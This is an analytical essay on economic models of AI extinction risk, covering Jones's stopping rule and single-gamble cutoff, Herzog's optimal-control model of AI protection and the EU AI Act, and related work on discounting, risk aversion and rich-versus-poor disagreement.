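
Future generations are one reason to consider a 10 percent chance of extinction worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Suppose 8 billion people have an average of 40 years left, and humanity would otherwise last another 1,000 years at the same size. If a tenth of them die and births later restore the population, the world loses about 32 billion years of life. A 10 percent chance of extinction means an expected loss of 800 billion years, 25 times as much.

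The gap disappears if the population never recovers. In Jones's richer model, births are a fixed percentage of the population, so killing a tenth of people today makes every later generation a tenth smaller, and the expected loss of life is the same as from a 10 percent chance of extinction. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2025) concludes that reducing extinction risk is not uniquely cost-effective in standard population models. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the population would recover after a catastrophe.

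Other people object to the gamble itself, whatever the average number of deaths. A planner can share this attitude by maximising, for example, the expected square root of the surviving share of humanity. This value is 0.95 if a tenth of people die for certain and 0.90 if there is a 10 percent chance of extinction. This planner would accept the certain death of up to 19 percent of humanity to avoid the gamble, which many people would find just as troubling. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long run future* argues more generally that no known way of combining people's attitudes to risk gives acceptable results when the number of people depends on the choice. Caution can even weaken the case for preventing extinction, because humanity's survival carries its own risks, such as a very bad future.

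*The Economics of p(doom)* offers a simpler reply, which is that any extra weight society gives extinction can be added to the discount rate, and the results cover many discount rates. I don't find this convincing. A higher discount rate reduces the value placed on the future that extinction would destroy, so in a one-off gamble it can make the planner more willing to take the risk, whereas extra weight on extinction should make the planner less willing.

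Actual spending suggests that societies may care less about extinction than the total value of individual lives implies. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a discussion of Jones's work on spending, estimates that the US spent about $3 billion to cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out its population within ten years by roughly 1.2 in 100,000. That comes to about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the figure that Jones uses. But Chevalier notes that the public may misjudge very small probabilities and that countries can free-ride on each other's defences, so low spending is weak evidence that people care little about extinction.

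A direct way to include the objection is to subtract an extra loss, E, if humanity dies out, which makes expected welfare (1 − p)·V − p·E. In the earlier example, where AI raises the value of the future from 100 to 150, setting E at 100 lowers the break-even risk from 33 to 20 percent. E is hard to choose because the value of a statistical life comes from risks that people face one at a time, such as car accidents, and doesn't measure how much worse it would be for everyone to die at once.

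## When is protection against AI risk all or nothing?

A government that allows some AI use still has to decide how much effort to put into protection. The best level depends on how harm grows as risk builds up. If every unit of risk does the same amount of harm, the government should protect fully or not at all. If harm accelerates, the best plan can include decades of moderate protection. Herzog assumes that harm accelerates but still concludes that the best effort against existential risk is either none or the maximum.

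### Choosing only how much AI to use

In the basic version of the model, the planner chooses AI use, L, at every moment until an end date T. The benefits U(L) rise with L by less and less, and the disutility of risk P(L) rises by more and more. AI use also runs down a stock, S, which Herzog calls economic stability:

S′ = −L, with S(0) = s₀ and S(T) ≥ 0.

Here S stands for stability, not the probability of survival. Herzog first describes S as output that grows exponentially with AI use, but then assumes that AI use reduces S because more AI exposes the economy to future catastrophes. These descriptions conflict, and the optimisation uses only the second.

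Stability doesn't appear in the welfare function, so the planner gains nothing from having it and treats it as a budget for AI use. Lecture notes from the University of Oslo use the same equation for a non-renewable resource, with extraction in place of AI use. The Hamiltonian is H = W(U(L), P(L)) − λL, and setting its slope to zero gives

W_U·U′(L) + W_P·P′(L) = λ,

where W_U and W_P are the changes in welfare from one more unit of benefit and one more unit of disutility. The left side is the net gain from a little more AI, and λ is the price of the stability it uses up. Because S doesn't appear in H, this price never changes. Herzog calls it "evident" that λ is zero at the end date, and therefore at every date, so the planner should expand AI until the net gain from a little more is zero.

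A final shadow price of zero is correct only if some stability remains at the end. *A quick introduction to Optimal Control* cautions that this isn't always the right end condition, and here the stock of stability can't fall below zero. Accinelli Gamba and Ruiz Galindo (2008), in *Economía Ambiental y Control Óptimo*, study a company extracting a natural resource under the same constraint. In their model, the shadow price is zero if some of the resource remains, and otherwise it is a constant that can be positive. Herzog acknowledges the need to check that stability lasts until T, but doesn't work out what the planner should do if it runs out.

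When the initial stock s₀ limits AI use, the planner should spread it evenly over the planning period and set L = s₀/T, because each extra unit of use at a given moment brings a smaller net gain. Suppose welfare is 10·ln(1 + L) − 4L − L²/2, which is highest at L = 1, and T is 50 years. With an initial stock of 60, the planner chooses L = 1 and ends with 10 units unused, so λ is zero. With an initial stock of 20, the planner chooses L = 0.4, and λ is 10/1.4 − 4 − 0.4, or about 2.74. The length of the planning period then matters as much as anything about AI, because doubling T halves the best level of use.

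### The rule for protection

In the extended version, risk is a stock that builds up over time and the planner also chooses protection effort, A, between zero and Ā. Protection uses up stability at the same rate as AI does:

P′ = αL − βA − κP

S′ = −A − L

As before, κ is the share of the risk that fades each year. Herzog calls β, the risk that a unit of protection removes, the efficacy of regulation. With two stocks there are two shadow prices, λ_P for risk, which is negative, and λ_S for stability. The Hamiltonian is

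H = W(U(L), P) + λ_P(αL − βA − κP) − λ_S(A + L).

The terms in H that contain A sum to (−βλ_P − λ_S)A, so H is linear in A. The planner protects fully if −βλ_P is greater than λ_S and not at all if it is smaller. A unit of protection removes β units of risk, each worth −λ_P, and reduces stability by one unit, worth λ_S. Herzog's verbal explanation reverses this comparison by attributing the no-protection case to AI's impact on stability being less than the risks. The planner actually chooses no protection when the lost stability would be worth more than the risk removed.

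The condition for AI use, which Herzog assumes is above zero, is W_U·U′(L) = λ_S − αλ_P. Combining it with the rule for protection removes λ_S. The planner should protect fully when

W_U·U′(L) < −(α + β)λ_P.

AI and protection compete for the same budget, so the test is whether to move one unit of that budget from AI to protection. Moving it gives up the marginal benefit of AI, but avoids the α units of risk that the AI would have added and removes another β units.

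The same condition shows that stability always runs out in the extended version. Risk left over at the end date does not reduce the planner's welfare, so λ_P is zero at that date and λ_S equals the marginal benefit of AI, which is positive. A positive λ_S means S(T) = 0. The basic version's shortcut of a zero shadow price therefore never applies once the model includes protection and accumulating risk.

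Herzog doesn't solve for λ_P over time, but its equation, λ_P′ = κλ_P − W_P, has a simple solution. Let m be the marginal harm, −W_P, the welfare that society loses each year from one more unit of risk. Then the benefit of a unit of protection at time t is

−βλ_P(t) = β·∫ₜᵀ m(s)·e^(−κ(s−t)) ds.

This is β times the sum of future marginal harm, with the harm in each later year multiplied by the share of today's risk that still remains. The sum covers fewer years as the end date T approaches and is zero at T. Since the price of stability stays positive, the planner always stops protecting before T, however effective protection is.

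### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose marginal harm is 1 at every level of risk, κ = 0.1, T = 50, and the price of stability, λ_S, stays at 2. The benefit of protection is then 10β(1 − e^(−0.1(50−t))), and the planner protects as long as this exceeds 2.

| Efficacy β | Benefit at the start | Years of full protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.99 | 0 |
| 0.21 | 2.09 | 19.6 |
| 0.25 | 2.48 | 33.9 |
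| 0.5 | 4.97 | 44.9 |
| 1 | 9.93 | 47.8 |

With β = 0.5, the planner protects fully for about 44.9 years and then stops, while with β = 0.2 the planner never protects. This illustrates Herzog's Lemma 2, in which the best degree of regulation depends on its efficacy. When the end date is far away, the benefit of protection is close to βm/κ, so protection is worthwhile if β is above κλ_S/m, which is 0.2 here. The threshold rises with κ because removing a risk that fades quickly by itself brings less benefit.

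The sudden change between β = 0.2 and β = 0.21 comes partly from holding λ_S, the price of stability, fixed. In the full model, λ_S depends on how much stability the planner wants to use. Suppose the benefit of AI is 10·ln(1 + L), α is 0.2 and Ā is 0.5. With β = 0.5, an initial stock of about 115 makes λ_S equal to 2. If β falls to 0.2 with the same stock, protection becomes less attractive, which frees stability for AI and lowers λ_S to about 1.8. At this price the planner protects fully for the first 27 years. The planner gives up protection altogether only when β is below about 0.155.

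Full protection doesn't eliminate the risk. With β = 0.5, the planner starts with AI use of about 1.5, which adds 0.3 to the risk each year, while full protection removes 0.25. If AI use and protection stayed at these levels, risk would settle at about 0.5, compared with 3 without protection.

### The gap in the proof

Herzog's Lemma 1 states that the optimal level of protection, A, is never strictly between zero and its maximum, Ā. If it were, the planner would be indifferent about a little more protection, so λ_P would equal −λ_S/β. Since λ_S is constant, λ_P would be too, and its equation would reduce to κλ_P = W_P, so marginal harm and therefore risk would also be constant. But risk is still positive at the end date, so λ_P must be zero there. Being constant, λ_P would then be zero throughout, which would make the marginal benefit of AI zero as well. This contradicts the assumption that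 more AI always brings some benefit.

The argument excludes an interior A that lasts until the end date. It doesn't exclude one that stops earlier, because λ_P can stay constant for decades and then move to zero after the planner stops protecting. During such a stretch, risk stays at the level P̂ where

m(P̂) = κλ_S/β.

AI use is also constant, at the level where W_U·U′(L) = λ_S(1 + α/β), and protection just offsets the risk that AI adds and natural decay doesn't remove:

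A = (αL − κP̂)/β.

The equation determines P̂ only if marginal harm varies with risk. If marginal harm is always 1, as in the worked example, it can't equal κλ_S/β, which is 0.4 when β = 0.5, so the best plan is all or nothing. But Herzog assumes welfare is strictly concave in P, so each unit of risk does more harm than the one before. A middle stretch is then possible whenever the A it requires is within the allowed range and the end date is far enough away.

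For example, suppose the harm from risk is P²/20 a year, so that marginal harm is P/10. With β = 0.5, λ_S = 2 and the other numbers as before, P̂ is 4, AI use is about 2.57 and protection is about 0.23, a little under half of the maximum. If risk starts at 4, the best plan is to keep protection at 0.23 for about 30 years and then have none for the last 20. If risk starts higher, the planner protects fully until it falls to 4, and if it starts lower, the planner doesn't protect until it rises to 4. Caputo's *Optimal Control and Resources* gives the standard result that a path satisfying the conditions for an optimum is the best one overall if the Hamiltonian is concave in the stocks and the controls together. The Hamiltonian is concave here, so the moderate plan beats every plan that only switches between none and the maximum.

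The pattern is the same as in a fishery, where the fleet stops fishing until the stock recovers and then catches the yearly growth. It also appears in pollution economics. *The Optimal Control of Pollution* (Keeler, Spence and Zeckhauser, 1971) models an economy that can spend part of its output on cleaning up. Clean-up spending enters the Hamiltonian linearly, as protection does in Herzog's, yet the model has a steady state with moderate spending, which the paper calls the Golden Age. If the amount of capital is fixed, the best policy is to go directly to the level of pollution at which, in the symbols used here, m(P̂) = (ρ + κ)·u′(c)/β. This is the same condition as for P̂, except that it adds a discount rate ρ and society gives up consumption instead of stability.

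In the numerical example by Keeler and colleagues, society spends 7 percent of output on clean-up in one steady state, the Golden Age. In the other, the Murky Age, it does no clean-up, consumes 18 percent more and has almost four times as much pollution. Utility is slightly higher in the Golden Age, 16.23 against 16.08, but they point out that with other numbers it could be higher in the Murky Age.

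All-or-nothing protection also depends on the assumption that each unit of protection uses up the same amount of stability as the last. Caputo analyses a firm that has to clean up a hazardous spill by a deadline, with costs that rise with the square of the pace. The firm cleans up some of the spill every day and works gradually faster as the deadline approaches. If protection in the worked example used up A + 1.5A² units of stability instead of A, the best effort would start at 0.49, fall to 0.19 by year 40 and reach zero at about year 45, even with constant marginal harm. Halkos and Papageorgiou (2016), in *Dynamical Methods Applied in Natural Resource Economics*, also find that moderate clean-up is best in their basic model, because they assume that clean-up has diminishing benefits.

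### The end date and the fading of risk

Two other assumptions lower the value of protection in Herzog's model. The first is that the planner ignores any risk left at the end date. In Caputo's model, a firm pays a fine for each unit of hazardous substance left at the deadline, so the final shadow price equals the fine instead of zero. A government planning for AI could put a similar charge on leftover risk. With a marginal harm of 1 a year and 10 percent of the risk fading each year, a leftover unit does 10 units of harm in total. If the planner counts this harm, the benefit of protection with β = 0.5 is 5 throughout, and the planner never stops protecting.

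The charge also changes AI use. Without it, the planner in the worked example raises AI use from 1.5 at the start to 4 at the end date, because risk created in the last few years has little time to do harm before the planner stops counting. With the charge and the same price of stability, AI use stays at 1.5. The increase without the charge therefore results from the planner's cutoff and is not evidence of when AI is safe.

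The second assumption is that risk fades. Herzog attributes this to a "law of diminishing disutility" and applies it to existential risks. Some AI dangers probably fade, for instance as people retire old systems or repair security flaws, but extinction or a permanent loss of control would not. If κ is zero, the benefit of protection in the worked example is β for each remaining year. The planner with β = 0.2 and λ_S = 2, who never protected when 10 percent of the risk faded each year, then protects fully for 40 years.

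Cropper (1980), in *Pollution Aspects of Nuclear Energy Use*, treats radioactive material that escapes into the environment as permanent, because plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years. In the first of two models, the amount that escapes is proportional to the energy society produces, regardless of safety measures. The harm from another kilowatt-hour eventually exceeds the benefit, and society permanently stops producing nuclear energy. In the second model, society can also choose how much to spend on safety, and can produce some nuclear energy without adding to the stock of escaped material.

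The difference between the two models reflects a dispute over nuclear technology at the time. Supporters of breeder reactors argued that enough spending on safety could reduce emissions to effectively zero, while critics believed a significant chance of a release would always remain. For AI, the corresponding dispute is about the size of βĀ, the most risk that protection can remove in a year. If βĀ is at least as large as αL, society can use AI at level L indefinitely without adding to the danger, even when κ is zero. If βĀ is smaller, the danger keeps growing at that level of use.

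### Does the model recommend prohibition or laissez-faire?

According to the abstract of Herzog's paper, the best policy on existential risks is either a ban on the technology or no intervention. Lemma 1, however, concerns protection, A, whereas a ban means setting AI use, L, to zero. Herzog rules out L = 0 by assumption when solving for L, so a ban can't be a result of the model.

Even with no protection (A = 0), the planner limits AI use to the level at which its marginal benefit equals λ_S − αλ_P, and this limit tightens as AI becomes more dangerous. With full protection, AI use is still substantial. Both of Herzog's corner solutions therefore include an intermediate policy on AI itself, as implied by the paper's Theorem 2, under which society should define an optimal level of AI use.

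Once L = 0 is allowed, the model recommends a ban on AI whenever the benefit of the first unit of use is no greater than λ_S − αλ_P. With a first-unit benefit of 10, marginal harm of 1 and the price of stability at 2, this requires α to be above 0.8. If α is 1 and protection is too weak to be worthwhile, the planner bans AI for about 34 years, then permits it for the last 16 because the end date is near. If the planner also counted the risk left at the end date, the cost of the first unit would be 12 throughout and the ban would be permanent.

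Keeler and colleagues' second model gives a better reason for a temporary ban. It describes a pollutant that is useful in production, such as the insecticide DDT. If the stock in the environment is above a critical level, the best policy is to stop producing the pollutant until enough has decayed, and then to increase production gradually. The faster the pollutant decays, the higher the critical level and the less likely a ban is to be optimal. They thought that DDT decays so slowly that a complete ban might be close to optimal. They also conclude that a permanent ban is never optimal, but this follows from their assumption that a tiny stock of pollution does almost no marginal harm. The same assumption rules out a ban when the harm from AI is kL²/2.

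All these models assume the environment keeps absorbing pollution no matter how much there is. Withagen and Toman (1998), in *Accumulative Pollution, "Clean Technology," and Policy Design*, consider pollutants that poison the biological processes that break them down. Above a certain stock, the environment permanently loses its ability to recover. More than one policy can then satisfy the conditions for an optimum, so a planner has to compare total welfare under each. Depending on the case, the best policy either preserves the environment or leaves it completely degraded.

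This could apply to AI if, for example, AI systems became so numerous that they copied themselves faster than anyone could remove them. A term like κP assumes the opposite, that the amount of risk fading each year grows with the level of risk. If there is a threshold, a very strict limit on AI may be worthwhile to keep risk below it, even though the same limit would bring little benefit once society had crossed it. Withagen and Toman also note that bans depend on alternatives. Governments could ban the chlorofluorocarbons that damaged the ozone layer because substitutes existed.

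### The EU AI Act

Herzog uses the model to assess the European Union's AI Act. The paper calls the Act's advance restrictions on extremely high-risk applications well founded, based on the corner solution for protection. That solution can't determine which applications to allow, because the model has a single level of AI use and a single stock of risk. The paper also recommends little or no regulation for lower-risk applications, based on a separate simulation of costs.

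A small extension shows what the same reasoning implies if applications differ. Suppose each has its own α and a benefit of 10·ln(1 + L), and let the price of stability be 2 and the cost of a unit of risk be 10. The best levels of use are:

| Risk added per unit of use, α | Best level of use |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 or more | 0 |

This supports banning the most dangerous applications, so Herzog's first recommendation can be right even though the lemma doesn't establish it. But it doesn't support leaving all other applications unregulated, because the best limits tighten steadily as α rises. An application just below the threshold for a ban should face restrictions almost as strict as a ban, and there is a good case for light regulation only where α is small.

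Herzog also concludes that effective regulation of global AI services needs a global level playing field. The model doesn't show this, because it has one planner and treats β as fixed. The claim is still plausible, since AI developers could move to countries with looser rules, which would lower β.

A stronger argument for all-or-nothing rules is that governments may find them easier to enforce. Keeler and colleagues generally favour moving gradually towards the best path over drastic measures, and they warn that choosing complete permission or a complete ban for simplicity can cause large losses when more precise policies are feasible. But they accept that a government may be able to ban a pollutant where merely reducing it would take an unworkable amount of administration, so a ban or no policy at all may be the best option it can carry out. A regulator may be in that position if it can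 detect whether a company is running a certain kind of AI system but can't measure how much.

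## How long should a government let risky AI run?

The simple model in Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (working paper 2023; *American Economic Review: Insights* 2024) leaves out protection. The planner decides only how long to run a productive but dangerous AI before switching it off for good. Running it for T years multiplies everyone's consumption by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate that AI brings, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the annual extinction risk.

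Since all the growth and danger arrive at once, survivors consume c = c₀e^(gT) every year for ever, with no further growth or risk. A summary of Jones's 2023 lecture at Markus' Academy, a Princeton lecture series, therefore describes T as the intensity of AI use, with years as a convenient way to think about it. Expected welfare for N people is

EU(T) = e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀e^(gT)).

### The stopping rule

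One more year of AI brings a probability δ of losing u(c), a person's utility, in every future year. It also raises consumption by a share g, which adds g·c·u′(c) to utility in every future year. N/ρ multiplies both effects and cancels. Dividing by c·u′(c) gives the rule that the planner should keep going while

v(c) < g/δ,

where v(c) is the value of a life-year in years of consumption.

For the average American, v is 6. If AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction, running it for another year gains 10 percent of consumption and costs 0.01 × 6, or 6 percent, so the planner should start. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2 percent, the cost rises to 12 percent and the planner shouldn't run AI at all.

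When risk aversion γ is 1 or more, v(c) rises as people get richer. Each year of AI then makes the next year less attractive, and once v(c) has reached g/δ the planner never wants to start again. The best T is therefore zero exactly when v(c₀) ≥ g/δ. With v at 6, the highest hazard at which it makes sense to start is g/6, which is 1.67 percent a year for 10 percent growth and 5 percent for 30 percent growth. Risk aversion plays no part in this test, because Jones fits the utility formula to a v of 6 whatever γ is. It does determine how long the AI runs:

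- T* = 1/δ − v(c₀)/g, if γ = 1 (log utility);
- T* = ln[(g/δ + 1/(γ−1)) / (v(c₀) + 1/(γ−1))] / (g(γ−1)), if γ is above 1.

With g = 10 percent and δ = 1 percent, Jones gets the first three results in this table. The last column follows from the same formulas.

| γ | Years of AI | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of extinction | Gain in expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% | 12% |
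| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0.7% |

At δ = 2 percent, all three planners choose to run AI for zero years. Jones calls the two hazards "completely made up", so the important result is how much the planners' choices change between them. With log utility, doubling the hazard from 1 to 2 percent moves the planner from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to banning AI.

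A 55-fold rise in consumption would be much larger than the rise in US real income per head since 1870, which Jones puts at about 18-fold. Over the past 40 years, that income has doubled, according to a Stanford Graduate School of Business article on Jones's work.

The small gains in the last column matter if the planner is unsure about γ. In this example, running AI for too long is a much worse error than stopping too early. If the planner runs AI for 40 years, believing γ is 1 when it is really 2, expected welfare falls by 22 percent. If the planner stops after 4.5 years when γ is really 1, welfare still rises by 2.8 percent, instead of 12 percent.

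Log utility also has the strange implication that safer technology leads the planner to accept a higher chance of extinction, because the planner runs AI for so much longer. The planner's total exposure, δT*, equals 1 − δv(c₀)/g, which rises as the hazard falls. If engineers halve the hazard from 1 to 0.5 percent, the planner runs AI for 140 years instead of 40 and accepts a 50 percent chance of extinction instead of 33. As the hazard approaches zero, the accepted chance approaches 63 percent. With γ = 2, the accepted chance of extinction never exceeds about 5.4 percent, whatever the hazard and the growth rate.

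### Risk aversion below 1

Jones concentrates on γ of 1 or more and leaves γ below 1 to the reader. That case matters because the model can then recommend never stopping. In the formula v(c) = ū·c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ), with today's consumption set to 1, a v of 6 today gives ū = 6 − 1/(1−γ).

When γ is below 1, c^(γ−1) shrinks as people get richer, so v(c) approaches 1/(1−γ). It falls towards that limit when γ is below 5/6, because ū is then positive, and rises towards it when γ is between 5/6 and 1, because ū is then negative.

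If γ = 0.5, ū is 4 and v(c) falls from 6 towards 2 as consumption grows. Growth then makes each further year of AI more attractive, so the point where v(c) = g/δ is the worst stopping date. With 10 percent growth and a 2 percent hazard, expected welfare from stopping after T years (leaving out N/ρ) is 4e^(−0.02T) + 2e^(0.03T). It starts at 6, falls to 5.94 after 5.75 years, returns to 6 after about 11.4 years and then rises without limit. Under the test v(c₀) ≥ g/δ, the planner would not start, since 6 is more than 5, but that test covers only the first step.

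The planner should therefore either never start AI or never stop it. For large T, expected welfare grows at the rate (1−γ)g − δ, so the planner should run AI forever if δ is below (1−γ)g, which is 5 percent in this example, and never start otherwise.

If γ is 0.9, ū is −4 and v(c) rises from 6 towards 10, so a compromise is possible again. At a hazard of 1.25 percent the planner should stop after about 69 years, having accepted a 58 percent chance of extinction. The full set of cases for 10 percent growth is:

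| γ | Never start | Run for a limited time | Run for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | δ of 5% or more | never best | δ below 5% |
| 0.9 | δ of 1.67% or more | δ between 1% and 1.67% | δ of 1% or less |
| 1 or more | δ of 1.67% or more | δ below 1.67% | never best |

The first row is doubtful because a positive ū means that someone who consumes nothing still has positive utility. With γ = 0.5, that person's utility is 4, two-thirds of the average American's. The all-or-nothing result therefore assumes that life with no food or shelter is still fairly good. Growiec and Prettner avoid this by giving a person at subsistence a utility of zero. With their formula, ū is negative whenever γ is below 1, so a stationary point in Jones's model would be a maximum. The "run for ever" result still holds, because its condition depends only on what happens at very high consumption. But most estimates of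 individual risk aversion are above 1, so Growiec and Prettner also prefer a higher γ.

### Why running for ever makes no sense here

In the example with γ = 0.5 and a 2 percent hazard, running AI for 100 years multiplies expected welfare by almost 7 and leaves a 13.5 percent chance of survival. Running it for 500 years multiplies expected welfare by about a million and leaves a 1 in 22,000 chance of survival. Every extension raises expected welfare further, so no stopping date is best. But a planner who never stops makes extinction certain. In this model people enjoy the extra consumption only after the AI has stopped, so nobody ever receives the gains that justified the plan.

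Houlden mentions the best-known form of this puzzle. Someone who maximises expected welfare should accept a 50–50 gamble between extinction and slightly more than double the welfare, and accept it again each time it is offered. After ten rounds, the chance of survival is below one in a thousand.

Part of the trouble comes from treating all the years as a single moment. Suppose people instead live through the years in which AI runs and consume more as it grows. An endless run then has a value, because people enjoy decades of rising consumption before the catastrophe, which comes after 50 years on average at an annual hazard of 2 percent. With γ = 0.5 and a discount rate of 4 percent, the planner prefers the endless run to no AI if the hazard is below about 3.1 percent, compared with 5 percent before. This preference is grim but coherent, and expected welfare becomes infinite again only at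 hazards of 1 percent or less.

### Rich and poor countries

Jones points out that because v rises with income, rich and poor people should disagree about AI even if they agree on the facts and have the same γ. The stopping rule shows how large the disagreement can be.

Take γ = 2, 10 percent growth and a 2 percent hazard, so that the planner stops when v(c), here 7c − 1, reaches 5. That happens at 0.857 times average American consumption, or about $34,300. The United States is already past that point and should ban AI. A poorer country should run it until its people consume $34,300 each:

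| Consumption per person | v(c) today | Years of AI | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| $20,000 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 10% |
| $12,000 | 1.1 | 10.5 | 19% |

With higher risk aversion, the poorer country should let risky AI run longer. With log utility, a country at $12,000 has a v of 4.8 and should stop after two years. At γ = 2, an extra dollar is worth 11 times as much there as in the United States, compared with 3.3 times with log utility, so the country gains much more from growth. As before, the formula breaks down below about $5,700.

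This disagreement matters because one country's use of AI could cause extinction everywhere. The government of a country at $12,000 that maximised only its own citizens' welfare would expose Americans to a 19 percent chance of extinction, although their own government would accept none. A worldwide ban imposed by the American government would prevent the poorer country from nearly tripling its consumption.

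Suppose half the world consumes $40,000 per person and half consumes $12,000, and AI raises everyone's consumption by the same percentage. A planner who adds up everyone's utility would let AI run for 6.2 years, with a 12 percent chance of extinction. Treating everyone as consuming the average of $26,000 would give only 2.8 years, because it understates how much the poorer half gains. The planner would ban AI only if the poorer group made up no more than about 7 percent of the world.

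Cost-benefit analysis often instead adds up what people would pay. The first year of AI is worth a gain of $936 a year to each person in the poorer country and a loss of $800 to each American. A planner who adds up these amounts would ban AI if the poorer group were less than 46 percent of the population. If that group's share is between 7 and 46 percent, the choice between a ban and several years of AI depends entirely on whether the planner values a dollar equally for everyone.

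All of this assumes that the poorer country shares in the growth. If the United States kept all of it, the poorer country would bear the danger and get nothing, and both would want a ban.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that the old and the sick should want AI sooner too. Age makes no difference in Jones's simple model, because having more years left raises the loss from dying and the gain from extra consumption in the same proportion. In Bostrom's model AI also lengthens lives, so people who would otherwise die soon have the least to lose from an early launch and the most to lose from waiting. Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the worst-off makes the best launch date earlier.

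### What changes when growth and danger take time

The simple model unrealistically assumes that everything happens at once, but this matters fairly little when γ is 1 or more. If AI instead runs for T years while people live and consume, running it a little longer at any moment still adds a probability δ of losing the future and still raises consumption in that future by a share g, so the stopping rule is the same.

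Growth without AI does change the answer. In Jones's model, the economy stops growing when AI is switched off, which makes AI look better than it is. Houlden adds 2 percent growth after the switch-off and spreads the risk over time. With these changes, the optimal time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15 for a planner with close to log utility, and some planners who would have run AI for a short time now never run it at all.

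The reason is easiest to see with log utility. If g₀ is growth without AI, the planner should continue while

v(c) + g₀/ρ < (g − g₀)/δ.

The right side is smaller than before because AI adds only the difference between the two growth rates. The left side is larger because extinction now destroys a future in which people would have kept getting richer. With a hazard of 1 percent and a discount rate of 4 percent, the rule gives 15 years for log utility, in line with Houlden's result. For γ = 2, the corresponding calculation gives zero years, down from 4.5.

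The discount rate no longer cancels out. A planner with log utility runs AI for 10 years at a discount rate of 2 percent and not at all at 1 percent, because a more patient planner puts more weight on the growth that would have happened without AI. Houlden finds that this ordinary growth matters less if AI brings growth of 30 percent a year.

Danger that exists even without AI is a reason to run AI for longer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that static models treat stagnation as perfectly safe, and Bostrom likewise rejects a risk-free baseline. Let δ₀ be the yearly hazard that remains without AI. The rule becomes v(c) < g/(δ − δ₀), since only the additional danger counts against AI. If the hazard is 2 percent with AI and 0.5 percent without it, g/(δ − δ₀) is 6.67 and the United States should run AI after all, though only for about a year if γ is 2. If δ₀ is as large as δ, stopping does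 not reduce the danger, so the planner should never stop.

But AI can leave danger behind after the switch-off, for example because other people have copied it. Suppose any use at all adds a permanent hazard of 0.1 percent a year. With a discount rate of 1 percent, this cuts the value of the future by 9 percent. The planner with γ = 2 stood to gain only 1.4 percent, so that planner's best policy is a ban. The ability to switch AI off completely is therefore one of the model's most important assumptions, and it is separate from the assumptions about how people value consumption.

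The hazard may also change while the AI runs. If it starts at 1 percent and rises by a tenth of a percentage point each year, the log planner should run the AI for about 5 years instead of 40, and the planner with γ = 2 should run it for 2.5 years instead of 4.5. If the hazard falls over time, the test at the start can give the wrong answer. Suppose the hazard is 3 percent for five years, while engineers learn, and 0.5 percent after that. The first year alone is not worth the risk at any γ. The log planner should still start, because the benefits of the later years outweigh the early danger, but the planner with γ = 2 should not.

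### When AI also adds people

Houlden considers AI that raises the population as well as consumption, for instance through better medicine. If the population grows at rate n while AI runs, the planner keeps running it as long as v(c) < g/(δ − n). With a hazard of 1 percent and population growth of 0.5 percent, the planner with γ = 2 runs AI for 11 years instead of 4.5. If n is at least as large as δ, the planner never stops, even though utility from consumption has a ceiling. This paradox returns because the planner values a tiny chance of a vast population as much as the certainty of a small one.

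harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, works on this weakness in Jones's other model, a one-off gamble. When AI doubles population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, a planner who counts every additional person in full accepts a 52 percent risk of extinction. Counting the logarithm of the population reduces this to 36 percent, and a more sharply curved formula reduces it to 8 percent. harsimony also warns that a society which applied a generous cutoff at every new decision about AI would eventually ruin itself. Neither of Jones's models has more than one decision, so neither can show this.

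### When nobody can switch it off

*The Economics of p(doom)* models an all-or-nothing choice with no later decision to stop, because Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible. They calculate how many years of rapid growth would make up for certain extinction afterwards. With a 3 percent discount rate, 30 percent growth with AI and 1.75 percent without it, the result is 42 years for log utility, 196 years for γ = 1.5 and 379 years for γ = 2.

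The longer figures depend heavily on where the utility formula puts zero. Working backwards from the tables, today's consumption must be about 47,000 times the level at which life is only as good as death. For someone who consumes $40,000, that level is less than a dollar a year. It makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption if γ is 1.5 and about 47,000 years if γ is 2, where Jones uses 6. Repeating the calculation with a v of 6 gives much shorter times:

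| γ | Years needed, Growiec and Prettner | Years needed if v(c₀) = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 34 |
| 1.5 | 196 | 63 |
| 2 | 379 | 85 |

The same choice affects their results for danger that builds up gradually. In the version where the yearly hazard levels off at a maximum, the planner with γ = 1.5 accepts AI only if that maximum is below about 0.009 percent. At γ = 0.7 the limit is about 9 percent, the same as (1−γ)g in Jones's static model. The two models agree closely when γ is below 1 because consumption growth outweighs the starting point. When γ is above 1, much of the planner's near-total refusal of risk comes from assuming a subsistence level too low for anyone to live on.

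## How much extinction risk is worth taking in a single gamble?

Jones's second model treats AI as a single gamble that can't be stopped once taken. Everyone dies on the first day with probability p, and otherwise consumption grows faster forever. The key quantity is the value of p at which the best policy changes from adoption to a ban.

Let U be the discounted total of everyone's utility from now on. Adopting AI is better than a ban if (1 − p)·U(AI) is greater than U(no AI). The largest acceptable risk, the risk cutoff, is therefore

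δ* = 1 − U(no AI)/U(AI).

An AI that makes the future worth 25 percent more justifies an extinction risk of up to 20 percent, and one that doubles its value justifies up to 50 percent. The planner can calculate this maximum risk, δ*, without estimating how dangerous AI is. This is partly why Jones prefers this model to the first, which needs a made-up hazard.

### What infinite wealth is worth

If today's consumption is 1, consumption grows at rate g and γ is above 1, Jones's formula for U, per person alive today, is

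U = ū/r − 1/[(γ − 1)(r + (γ − 1)g)].

Here r is the discount rate minus population growth, which Jones sets at 2 percent. The first term is the value of living at the utility ceiling, ū, from today on. The second is the shortfall, which is what people lose because they haven't reached the ceiling yet. Faster growth shrinks the shortfall but doesn't change the first term.

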